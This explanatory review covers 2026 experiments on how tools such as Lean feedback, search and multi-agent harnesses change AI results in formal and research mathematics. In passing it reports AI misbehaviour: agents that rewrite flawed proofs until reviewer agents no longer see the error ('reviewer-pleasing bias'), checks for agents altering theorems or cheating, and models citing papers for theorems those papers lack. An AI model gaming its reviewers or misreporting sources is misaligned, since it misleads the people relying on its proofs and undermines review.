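In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately simple agent and added its parts one at a time. They tested it with Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 random problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. In each round, the agent writes a whole proof, and Lean returns the errors or, where the agent has left placeholders, the remaining goals. Once a proof compiles, another model checks that the agent hasn't changed the theorem or cheated in some other way.

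Making up to 50 independent attempts without feedback helped mainly on the easier problems and almost never produced a proof of the hardest ones. Adding feedback improved results more than any other component did.

In one published log, the agent had to prove that (a + b)² and (a − b)² both equal a² + b² when a and b are elements of a ring with ab = −ba. The proof takes one line on paper, because (a + b)² expands to a² + ab + ba + b² and the middle terms cancel. But Lean stores the sum as (a² + ab) + (ba + b²), so the agent couldn't directly replace ab + ba with 0. After Lean rejected a draft, the agent worked out how to move the brackets, and the next version compiled.

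In the simplest version with feedback, the agent sees only its last attempt, so it tends to repeat older mistakes. Requena and colleagues tried giving it memory in two ways, either by showing it its last five attempts or by letting it keep notes on what it had learned. Both helped, and memory gave the second-largest improvement. With notes, the agent proved 7% more theorems on average than with the five attempts, at a 20% lower total cost.

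Finally, the researchers added a search engine for Mathlib and ordinary web search, which improved the results further, but only marginally. The agent already had feedback from Lean and a memory by then. Nobody ran it with search alone, so the experiment can't show how useful search would have been without Lean's feedback.

With feedback alone, 13% of failed proofs first went wrong at a name that Lean didn't recognise. With memory and search added, the share fell to 7% and the number of such errors fell by about half. The number of proofs that failed because of unsolved goals stayed almost the same. The additions therefore seem to have reduced the rounds the agent spent on names and syntax, leaving more for the argument itself. The published comparison of these two versions doesn't separate the effect of search from that of memory.

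More computation also helped without any new tool. Requena and colleagues found that raising the limit on Claude's reasoning from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens improved the agent as much as doubling the number of rounds, at a lower cost.

### A hundred tool calls

An earlier agent from the same company, Axiomatic AI, first appeared in October 2025 and produced a more dramatic result. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 by itself with an agent that runs on the same model and can edit files, compile them, inspect goals and search Mathlib.

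| Problems | Claude Sonnet 4 alone | Ax-Prover |
|---|---|---|
| 300 competition problems | 5% | 51% |
| 100 algebra exercises | 8% | 64% |
| 134 problems in quantum theory | 40% | 96% |

The agent's score is more than double the model's on all three sets, but the model alone had only one attempt at each proof. The agent could call the model up to 200 times in 25 minutes and had separate instructions for planning, proving and checking. Breen and colleagues did not test Claude with the same budget and no tools, so the comparison does not separate the effect of tools from that of the extra calls and instructions.

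On 100 of the competition problems, none of which had a known Lean proof, the agent averaged about 101 tool calls per run. Roughly 37 of these edited the proof file, 31 checked for errors with Lean, 8 inspected the current goal, and only about 10 searched for theorems. The prompt told the agent to check every step with Lean, which partly explains the number of error checks, but the agent chose when to search.

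The algebra exercises are easier than their description as "graduate or research-level" mathematics suggests. They come from the first two chapters of a standard textbook. One is to prove that if s is a reflection of a regular polygon and r is a rotation, then every element sr^i has order 2, meaning that applying it twice changes nothing. Since r^i s = s r^(−i), the square of sr^i is s² r^(−i) r^i, which is the identity. Claude probably found writing the Lean harder than the mathematics.

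### Three tools in all eight combinations

The April 2026 study by Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues is the most systematic of these experiments. GPT-5.2 translated theorem statements into Lean with every combination of Lean feedback, search and a specialised translation model called Herald. A tool's main effect is the average score of the four combinations that include it minus the average of the four that don't. The combinations with feedback average 60.6% and those without it average 28.3%, so feedback's main effect is 32.3 points.

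In June the same team repeated the experiment on 227 statements from the same four textbooks (*Beyond Compilation*). The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of faithful translations.

| Effect | April, 400 statements | June, 227 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Lean feedback | +32.3 | +27.2 |
| Search | +6.8 | +8.5 |
| Translation model | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Search when there is no feedback | +12.4 | +13.9 |
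| Search when there is feedback | +1.3 | +3.1 |
| Interaction of feedback and search | −11.1 | −10.8 |
| Interaction of feedback and translation model | −5.9 | −4.6 |

In June, search again added little once an agent had feedback. The gain was 3.1 points (95% interval −1.3 to +7.7), too small to distinguish from zero. The two experiments agree closely, but they used the same model and textbooks, so they aren't independent evidence.

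Extra attempts can't explain most of the main effect of feedback. Only one of the four comparisons used to calculate it involves the bare model, which had a single attempt. In the other three, all the agents had the same step limit, and feedback still raised the April score by 24.5 to 34.3 points.

Herald is a much smaller model trained to write Lean. Its drafts raised the April score by 3.9 points without feedback and lowered it by 2 points with feedback. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 may stick too closely to a poor draft. The apparent harm may also be due to chance, because the interaction between drafts and feedback was not statistically significant in June.

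Without Herald, access to search reduced the number of times the agent compiled a draft from 1,496 to 1,050, over the 384 statements with complete logs. The agent also made 1,726 lookups, so the total number of compilations and lookups rose by 86%. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues regard the drop in compilations as a gain in efficiency, but search saved effort only if a lookup takes much less effort than a compilation, including the model's work in reading the result.

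### Statements that compile but are wrong

Lean's messages don't prevent misformalizations. In the June experiment, feedback raised the share of statements that compiled by 49.3 points, but the share that also passed two judging models by only 27.2. Nearly half of the extra statements that compiled were therefore unfaithful, according to the judges. Human reviewers looked at all 67 of these rejections for the agent with all three tools, and in 54 cases a majority of the reviewers agreed with the judges.

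One of the rejected translations was of the theorem that a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The textbook assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix without one to be the zero matrix. The Lean statement compiles but is false, because the set that contains only the zero matrix meets all its conditions and doesn't contain the identity.

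The harness probably made this problem worse by ending a run as soon as Lean accepted a draft. The prompt included an instruction to check the meaning before finishing, but nothing enforced it. An agent that had to explain each condition in words after compiling might have caught some of these mistakes.

Search seems to have helped here. Among agents with feedback, the share of statements that compiled was 5.1 points lower for those with search, but the share that compiled and failed the judges was also lower, by 8.1 points. Perhaps the agents with search read more definitions before using them. Even so, the agent that mistranslated the matrix theorem had search and could have looked up Mathlib's definition of an inverse.

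The small average effect is also the net result of many changes in both directions. When search was added to an agent that had feedback but no Herald, 30 statements became faithful and 25 stopped being faithful. With one run per statement, some of these changes are random, so one can't conclude that search helped with those particular 30.

By October 2026, newer models no longer needed the tools for this task. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the 227 statements in one attempt without tools, and GPT-5.2, as the only judge, accepted 83.3% of their translations. The GPT-5.2 agent with all three tools had reached 57.7% with two judges. Using one judge is slightly more lenient, but it would change the agent's result by at most three statements.

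The newer models may have seen the public textbooks in training, but they also made few errors for a tool to fix. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of their translations that compiled, and a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real errors in only four. The review isn't independent, since Opus also judged its own work, and it had missed about one error in six in an earlier test against human labels.

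### When library search helps

Information about available lemmas mattered in one study. *Certifying Failed Lean Proof-Agent Searches with Exact Replay* reports an experiment on 100 gaps in proofs from CSLib, a public Lean project. BFS-Prover, which builds a proof one step at a time, filled 10 of them. For 74 of the others, the record of its search proved that repeating the same steps could never succeed.

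With the statements of available lemmas added to the prompt, the system filled 16 of these 74 gaps, compared with 6 for a wider search without the lemmas. Repeating the process raised the total from 10 to 39 of the original 100. A control that used the theorem's statement instead of the goals left over from the failed search filled 12 of the 74, so it isn't clear that the leftover goals matter.

| Study | Model | Task and budget | What search or lemmas added |
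|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Translate textbook statements in up to 24 steps | 12.4 points without Lean feedback, 1.3 with it |
| Requena and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Prove Putnam problems in up to 100 rounds | A small gain on top of feedback and memory |
| Ammanamanchi | Gemini | Prove 100 Lean tasks, with eight rounds in the main comparison | No reliable gain |
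| *Certifying Failed Lean Proof-Agent Searches* | BFS-Prover | Fill gaps in CSLib with a step-by-step search | 16 of 74 failures repaired, against 6 without lemmas |

These results are compatible if search helps mainly when an agent lacks a fact and can't get it another way. GPT-5.2 and Claude can probably recall much of Mathlib from training, and Lean's messages help them correct many of the names they get wrong. A model is less likely to recall lemmas from a smaller project like CSLib. An error message can show that a lemma doesn't exist, but it usually won't suggest one that the model didn't learn in training.

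The agent's step budget also matters. In the translation experiments, each lookup used up one of the agent's 24 steps, so an agent that searched had fewer chances to compile. This may be why search lowered the share of statements that compiled. Requena and colleagues' agent could make several lookups at once before each draft without losing a round. In the CSLib experiment, the lemmas were already in the prompt, so the system used none of its budget deciding what to look up.

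Gemini's results may also reflect a weakness of the models, which often used parts of older versions of Lean and Mathlib even though the prompt specified the version and they had search tools. Requena and colleagues found that 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's failed proofs and 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's tried to load a part of the library that Lean couldn't find, compared with 0.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's. Fixing such a mistake could take several rounds of an eight-round budget.

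This explanation is a guess, because the studies differ in model, task and budget. One could test it by running a single model on Mathlib and CSLib problems of similar difficulty, with and without search, and with lookups that don't count towards the limit.

### How far the results carry to research

None of these experiments removed tools from an agent working on an open problem. The translation studies required no proofs, and three of their four textbooks are for undergraduates. The Putnam problems are hard for people, but they have known solutions, and by January 2026 the best system had proved 668 of 672 in Lean.

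Requena and colleagues also ran their complete agent on more advanced material. It proved 59% of the theorems in LeanCat, a set of category theory problems, and 24% in FATE-X, the hardest part of an algebra benchmark. Specialised provers had solved none of the FATE-X problems in an earlier test. These results show that a simple loop can handle some advanced mathematics. The agent's average cost across all the benchmarks was $12.60 per problem. The ablations covered only the Putnam problems, so they don't measure how much each tool helped on the more advanced material. Search might contribute more in category theory, which depends on many specific definitions.

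The benefit of feedback is more likely to carry over, since a longer proof gives the model more places to make a mistake that Lean can detect. The gain also depends on the model. Requena and colleagues found that stronger models improved the most when run in the loop, which is consistent with the failure of the weaker Gemini models in AlphaProof Nexus. A model has to produce most of an argument before error messages can help it finish.

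Search within Mathlib has a further limit on open problems because, unlike search over papers, it finds only results that someone has already formalized.

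## AI co-mathematician: a full research system against its base model

The Lean studies changed one or a few tools at a time. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, presented in May 2026, allows only a cruder comparison between a whole research system and its base language model. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers, the system solved 48% and the model 19%. Both could run Python, but the system also had literature search, far more computing time, parallel lines of work and other agents to review its arguments, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one tool. In the First Proof project, where mathematicians referee AI proofs of unpublished results, the best such system has solved only one or two more problems out of ten than a model alone, at 27 to 52 times the cost.

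### How the system divides the work

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy of agents. The user talks to a project coordinator, which first settles the research question and goals, then starts one or more workstreams for each goal. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which can call on other agents to search the literature, write and run code, or prove a statement. The agents share a file system, so one workstream can use another's programs. Large searches can run on many cloud machines at once. The agents write all proofs in ordinary prose and do not use a proof checker.

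Reviewer agents decide when work is finished. Code must pass its tests, and a reviewer must accept both the code and the values the tests expect. Each workstream ends with a report, which several reviewers must approve unanimously. The same reviewers check every revision. If the workstream can't satisfy them, it refers the problem to the project coordinator, and the user sees a warning.

### 23 problems against nine

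Each FrontierMath problem has an answer that a program can check, often a whole number or a formula. Tier 4 had 50 problems at the time, two of them public. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, entered the other 48 into the system, and the system's developers saw neither the problems nor the agents' work. The system normally prompts its user for help when it gets stuck, but for this test it ran without a user. Its only goal was to solve the problem, and it had to answer within 48 hours. Most attempts finish well before the limit.

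The AI co-mathematician solved 23 of the 48 problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's 19% corresponds to nine. The co-mathematician solved three problems that no earlier system had, and missed only two that an earlier system had solved. If Gemini 3.1 Pro counts among those earlier systems, the co-mathematician missed at most two of the nine problems Gemini solved. In that worst case, it solved 16 problems that Gemini missed and missed two that Gemini solved. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 0.1% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation for the gap.

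These figures also imply that the earlier systems had together solved 22 problems, although none had scored as high as 48% alone. Different systems evidently solve different problems, which favours a system that makes many attempts.

### What differed besides the tools

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the settings for the current version of the standard test. The table compares them with those of the larger system.

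| | Standard test for a single model | AI co-mathematician |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Python, 30 seconds per call, nothing kept between calls | Persistent files, tests, many machines in parallel |
| Literature search | None listed | Yes |
| Limit | 1,000,000 tokens | 48 hours, no token limit |
| Models | One | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Deep Think |
| Organisation | One agent | Parallel workstreams |
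| Review | The model checks its own work | Reviewer agents |

The 29-point gap is the combined effect of all these differences. Zheng and colleagues credit the parallel branches, review cycles and tools together, and report no run with any of them removed. They also say that the system probably costs more to run than the models tested before it. Compute is therefore at least as serious a confound here as in the SageMath study. The gap also can't measure the value of having a code interpreter, because both the system and its base model had Python.

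The system uses Deep Think, so the underlying model was not quite the same in the two cases. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the system also did much better than a single call to Deep Think on a private set of 100 research problems. But that comparison is also uneven, since a single call uses much less computation than a long run of many agents.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports an older comparison of two GPT-5 Pro runs on the same 48 problems. One run used the ChatGPT web app, with web search and code, and the other used the standard test. The model solved six problems in each run, but only four were the same, so the two runs together solved eight. Web search brought no visible gain, though with so few successes it could still have a moderate effect. The second run added two problems, but a user without the answer key would have to work out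 which of two different answers was right.

Two more runs would separate the effect of the tools from that of the rest of the system. One would keep all the agents and the budget but remove literature search and persistent code. The other would give a single Gemini agent every tool and as many tokens as the full system uses.

### Two problems where a tool mattered

Zheng and colleagues describe two problems from their private set where the system seems to have succeeded because of its tools. The first was about geometric tilings. The system turned the core of the problem into a Boolean satisfiability problem, which asks whether variables can be set to true or false so that every given condition holds. It solved this with PySAT, a Python library for such problems.

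A simpler tiling question shows how the translation works. To test whether dominoes can cover a board, the translation creates a variable for each place where a domino could lie. For every square, one condition requires that at least one domino covers it, and further conditions rule out overlaps. A two-by-two board has four possible places and two solutions. If the solver reports that no solution exists, it has excluded every arrangement, provided the translation is right.

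The actual problem needed several non-trivial changes before it fitted this form. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think could also run code, but both tried to solve the problem by theory alone, which was far harder. Zheng and colleagues explain that the test setup made it difficult to develop and test larger programs. The useful feature was thus a workspace where an agent can build a program over many steps, which a bare interpreter would not have provided.

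The second problem was in representation theory, which studies symmetries by writing them as matrices. The system searched the literature, found the exact statements of the relevant theorems and applied them correctly. The other two models used more general theorems from the same area and could not match the theorems' conditions to the assumptions in the problem. Most attempts in Re²Math failed at this same step, even after a model had found a real theorem.

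Both examples are plausible, but the developers chose them and did not rerun the system without the tool. In a third example, on combinatorics, reviewers found logical errors similar to those the other models had made, and the system corrected them, so at least part of the gain came from review.

### When reviewers stop seeing the flaw

Review can also hide an error, a problem Zheng and colleagues call reviewer-pleasing bias. When an agent can't repair a flawed argument, the reviewers reject its report and the agent rewrites it each time. This ends when the reviewers approve a version, either because it is right or because they can no longer find what is wrong with it.

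Suppose one reviewer catches the flaw in any flawed version with probability 0.9, independently each time. The chance that at least one of ten flawed versions gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Requiring approval from three independent reviewers would reduce that chance to about 1%. But reviewers that run on the same model are likely to miss the same flaws, so the protection is probably weaker.

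Zheng and colleagues say that this failure is relatively rare, without giving a rate, and that people also find the resulting arguments hard to untangle. In the opposite failure, the reviewers never approve, so the agents revise endlessly and their reasoning often becomes more and more fictitious.

Other work suggests that AI reviewers miss many errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) compared AI checkers with the human referees of First Proof's second batch. An ordinary checker found 54% of the errors the referees had identified, and an improved method found 66%. About a quarter of each method's objections were counted as mistaken.

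*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines a single hidden error more closely. One of Aletheia's solutions to a First Proof problem about Lie groups contained a fatal mistake about multiplicity. GPT-5.4 had trouble showing exactly what was wrong, because explicit counterexamples are scarce online. It was also likely to object to the proof's assumption that the groups were linear, a harmless assumption that specialists on this topic usually make. To test whether a checking agent could find the real mistake, the researchers kept only the first of the solution's two proofs and stated the linearity assumption explicitly.

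A flaw can be useful if it stays visible. The mathematician Marc Lackenby gave the AI co-mathematician a problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions in group theory. The problem concerns "just finite" presentations. A presentation describes a group by generators and relations, and it is just finite if the group is finite but removing any relation would make it infinite. For example, the group with two elements has a just finite presentation with one generator a and the relation a² = 1. Without the relation, all powers of a are different and the group is infinite. Adding the redundant relation a⁴ = 1 gives a presentation that is not just finite, because the group stays finite when that relation is removed.

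The question was whether every finite group has a just finite presentation. One workstream wrote a proof that a reviewer rejected because of a gap. Lackenby read the rejected draft, liked its strategy and saw how to fill the gap, and the answer was yes. If the agents had reworded the proof until the reviewer approved it, he might not have known where the gap was.

Nobody graded the arguments in the FrontierMath run, so the 48% score does not show how many of the 23 solutions had sound proofs.

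### Earlier and later FrontierMath scores

An earlier figure for the effect of Python on FrontierMath scores was disputed. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its small reasoning model o3-mini solved about 9% of the problems without tools and 32% with Python. Given eight attempts at each problem without Python, the model solved 20%, so repeated attempts alone could produce nearly half of the apparent gain.

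Epoch AI then tested o3-mini with its own harness, which lets a model run Python, and got only 11%. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* lists possible explanations. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI had used a stronger harness, more computation or a different set of problems. Elliot Glazer, the benchmark's lead mathematician, said that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than ordinary users could. A commenter added that OpenAI had probably tested a better internal version of the model. The 23-point difference may therefore have had little to do with Python.

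On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and removed seven, which left 43. The AI co-mathematician and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both been tested on the old version. A system that solves a problem correctly usually gets no point if the reference answer is wrong, so both true scores may have been higher.

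Tier 4 can no longer show much about tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the corrected version, which fits solving 40 of the 41 private problems. Later in September 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last one. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old version, with solutions. There was no sign that this access helped GPT-5 Pro, since five of the eight problems it solved were among the 20 that OpenAI had not seen.

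### First Proof: the same model with and without a harness

First Proof tests whole arguments, on results that its contributors have proved but not published. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, writes that most evidence about AI mathematics does not come from controlled conditions, and points to First Proof as an independent assessment that does. (He is also one of the principal investigators behind a system in its second batch.)

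The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal experiment open to anyone. For some problems, OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* presents the best of several attempts, chosen by people, after an exchange between its model and ChatGPT. Such results can't show what a model does alone.

The organisers ran four systems themselves on the second batch, allowing 24 hours for ten problems and no human help. At least two specialists refereed each proof without knowing which system had written it. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) counts a proof as passing if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

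| System | Main model | Proofs that passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

The UCLA harness got passing grades on the same five problems as the model alone, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil, whose team includes several of the people behind IMProofBench, got passing grades on two problems that ChatGPT failed. It produced nothing for problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's service. ChatGPT solved that problem, so Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would probably have solved it too, for a total of seven. Momus also had technical faults, and nobody tested Gemini 3.1 Pro without Momus.

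Running ProofCouncil cost $36 to $86 for each of the four problems that it and ChatGPT both solved. The other five problems cost nearly $3,000 in total, and ProofCouncil solved two of them.

One of the two, problem 3, involves weights that add up to 1. Each weight counts with probability p and is otherwise ignored. The task is to find the values of p for which the total of the weights that count is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. Three equal weights show that p = 0.4 fails, because the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two of them count, which happens with probability 0.352.

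ChatGPT and the UCLA harness both based their proofs on two lemmas that are not in the papers cited for them. The referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA lemmas. ProofCouncil passed with a partial result, which settled the values of p above 1/3, p = 1/k for every whole number k, and p = 2/k for k of at least 6. It did not identify its main tool as a case of a known conjecture by Manickam, Miklós and Singhi. A search engine was of little use until someone recognised this connection, which could have led ProofCouncil to a published theorem that covers all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

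The other was problem 5, which asked whether a heat equation with random noise has at most one equilibrium distribution. ChatGPT skipped the main difficulty by citing a theorem as if it held for every starting state, when it holds only for almost every one. ProofCouncil found a new proof that all three referees rated essentially flawless. On problem 4, which every system failed, ChatGPT cited an earlier paper by the problem's author for a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem.

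The third batch, in October 2026, repeated the comparison with newer models. According to First Proof (2026), GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven of ten problems for $36, and ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888. Referees found the citations adequate in four of Astra's solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Jiang and colleagues warn against combining the two batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. A difference of two problems in one batch could easily be chance, but ProofCouncil did better in both batches.

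Another harness, MerLean, solved only four problems, although First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as one of MerLean's two base models. A harness can evidently make a strong model do worse. ProofCouncil also used GPT-6 Astra Pro and models from Anthropic and Google, so some of its advantage may come from these models.

According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean all had web search in the third batch, so search does not explain the differences in their results. The comparison therefore measures what a harness adds to a model that can already search.

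One ProofCouncil run costs about as much as 52 runs of GPT-6 Astra. Comparing them at equal cost would be a fairer test of the harness, but someone would still have to choose one proof per problem from the 52 attempts. An AI reviewer might choose a wrong proof because it missed the error.

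## Major open problems solved in 2026: what the tools did

First Proof gave every system the same ten problems, but there is no such comparison for the famous open problems that AI solved in October and November 2026. Public accounts of those solutions describe the ideas in the proofs much better than the tools used. Tools could have computed examples, found earlier work, helped in the search for the proof, or checked the proof afterwards, but only the checking is well documented.

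| Result | Examples | Earlier work | Search for the proof | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing | Not known | Not known | OpenAI model, finished 18 October | Lean version on 19 October |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | Not known | Not known | Internal Anthropic model | Two specialists, who reworked the proof |
| Aaronson–Ambainis | Not known | Not known | A startup's system, on the third day of a run | Lean and human experts |
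| Riemann hypothesis | Not known | Started partly from an OpenAI result of 6 October | Alpöge and Claude, 6 October to 16 November | Lean and several other checkers, by 21 November |

### Local smoothing

Christopher Sogge's local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, is about how strongly waves can focus. A wave can be enormous at one point for a moment, but Sogge conjectured that such moments are too brief to matter much on average.

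A circular ripple on a flat surface, with radius 1 and width 1/R, closes in on its centre. Its energy stays the same, so its height grows like 1/√s as its radius shrinks to s. The measure of a wave's size in the two-dimensional conjecture is the fourth power of its height, added up over the surface. The ripple covers an area proportional to s, so this total grows like s × (1/√s)⁴ = 1/s. When the ripple is smallest, s is about 1/R, so the total has grown by a factor of about R. Averaged over the whole collapse, the factor is only about ln R. For R = 1,000,000, the peak factor is about a million and the average is about 14.

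An exposition of the result, *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture* (2026), uses a focusing wave to show that the average sometimes grows at least as fast as log R. The proof gives a bound of (log R)², which is enough because the conjecture allows any growth slower than every fixed power of R.

The conjecture also implies the Kakeya conjecture, which says that any set containing a unit line segment in every direction has full dimension, though such a set can have zero volume. *A Kakeya estimate for sticky sets using a planebrush* (2026) reports that Wang and Zahl settled the three-dimensional case in 2025 and that OpenAI's proof settles every dimension.

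OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. So Lean checked a proof that had already been found. The key step was a new auxiliary differential equation, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have disclosed whether its model ran code, searched for papers or compiled anything in Lean while finding it.

People became involved mostly after the discovery. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to act as shepherds, who organise groups to understand the results. On their advice, it released the local smoothing proof as the model had written it. In one example of later human work, the paper on sticky sets reproves part of the Kakeya result in five or more dimensions by purely geometric methods.

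### 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The standard method takes about n³ steps. Computer scientists had found slightly faster methods, but they assumed that no method could lower either exponent and used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard too.

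Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), with exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves about 1% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. Nobody could have discovered such a small saving by timing programs on examples. Software may still have helped, for example by tuning the parameters that determine the exponents.

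Vassilevska Williams explains in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof. She and Alman, both specialists, then simplified and strengthened it, so the published proof is partly their work. She doesn't say what software the model had.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked how many fewer times a quantum computer needs to read its input than a classical one. If a quantum computer reads the input q times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2q in the input bits. They conjectured that if this probability varies noticeably from one input to another, at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on it.

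The condition on variation is needed because, without it, the average of a million bits would be a counterexample. No single bit has much influence on that average, which stays close to 1/2 for almost every input.

If the conjecture holds, an ordinary program can read the influential bit, substitute its value, and repeat with the simpler polynomial that remains. After a moderate number of reads, it can predict the quantum computer's answer on most inputs. So for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary program.

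The startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in early November, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* briefly reported. Its research system ran a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it. The system may have used Lean's error messages throughout its search, or the proof may have been translated into Lean only at the end. These facts are consistent with both.

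### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and the Riemann hypothesis says that all its non-trivial zeros lie on one line in the complex plane. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that this gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can be from its expected value. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is about 78,628. The hypothesis guarantees an error of less than about 550. People had already calculated trillions of zeros and found them all on the line, but as with Pólya's conjecture, checking more cases could not prove the hypothesis.

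The clearest record of tool use comes from an earlier project. In a paper dated 10 August, Claude (2026) raised the proven share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The result was a by-product of a failed attempt on the full Riemann hypothesis. During the search, Claude ran hundreds of Python scripts and downloaded 54 papers, and all 650 ideas from its first round failed. Anthropic says that after the discovery Claude wrote a Lean version with a member of staff, while two of the company's mathematicians studied the argument.

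The November proof builds on Stepanov's method, which proves an analogue of the hypothesis where one counts points on a curve instead of primes. The method constructs a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at each of these points. If the polynomial has degree D and each of the N points counts as a zero m times, then m × N is at most D, so there are at most D/m points. A large m gives a strong bound.

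Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to m, and Alpöge compares finding one to differentiating whole numbers. The solution uses theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates some of the missing multiplicity. Alpöge credits Claude with the surprising suggestion of chaining about √X lifts to handle primes up to X.

By Alpöge's account, he combined two ideas in a simpler setting and steered the work to the right analogue, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. One starting point was itself AI work, a determinant that OpenAI announced on 6 October. The timeline in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) runs from that announcement to 16 November, and Alpöge released the Lean proof four days later. His account is about mathematical ideas, and it isn't clear what else Claude ran in those six weeks, or whether a failed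 Lean draft ever changed the argument.

Much more is public about the checking. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared one day after the release. By then, dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two programs confirmed that the library proves exactly that statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted an exported copy of the proof. Using a copy protected the checkers from any malicious code in the original files. Two of the checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

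Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist, ran another check on his university's servers with the help of Claude Code. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems rely on.

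These checks also rule out false citations, as they do in AlphaProof Nexus. The need to prove every published theorem that Mathlib lacks probably accounts for part of the library's length. The checks don't show whether Claude recalled the theorems it needed or searched for them.

### Why these successes don't measure the tools

Nobody has published a run on any of the four problems with the same model and budget but without tools. Suppose a company tries 1,000 open problems with tools and announces the 20 it solves. Readers can't tell from the announcement whether the tools were needed for all 20 or for only one, because the model might have solved the other 19 without them.

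Most failed attempts are also unreported. OpenAI's release of 6 October is a partial exception, since Liu reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, from about 4,000 attempted problems. These figures don't give a success rate, because a family may cover several problems and about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for a sign error and revised fourteen. There seems to be no similar figure for the problems that Anthropic's models or Physical Superintelligence's system tried and failed to solve.

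Meanwhile the models kept improving. Henry Yuen proved a partial result in 2016 on quantum parallel repetition, a problem in quantum computing, and OpenAI's model later completed it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls trying GPT-5.5 on the same problem a month earlier, without much progress. Perhaps the newer model was better, or had more computation or better tools, or all of these. Comparing a spring attempt without tools to an autumn attempt with them would also not separate the effect of the tools from that of other changes.

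The amount of human guidance also varied widely. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta article that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. An expert who recognises a promising analogy may save a model more time than a search engine would.

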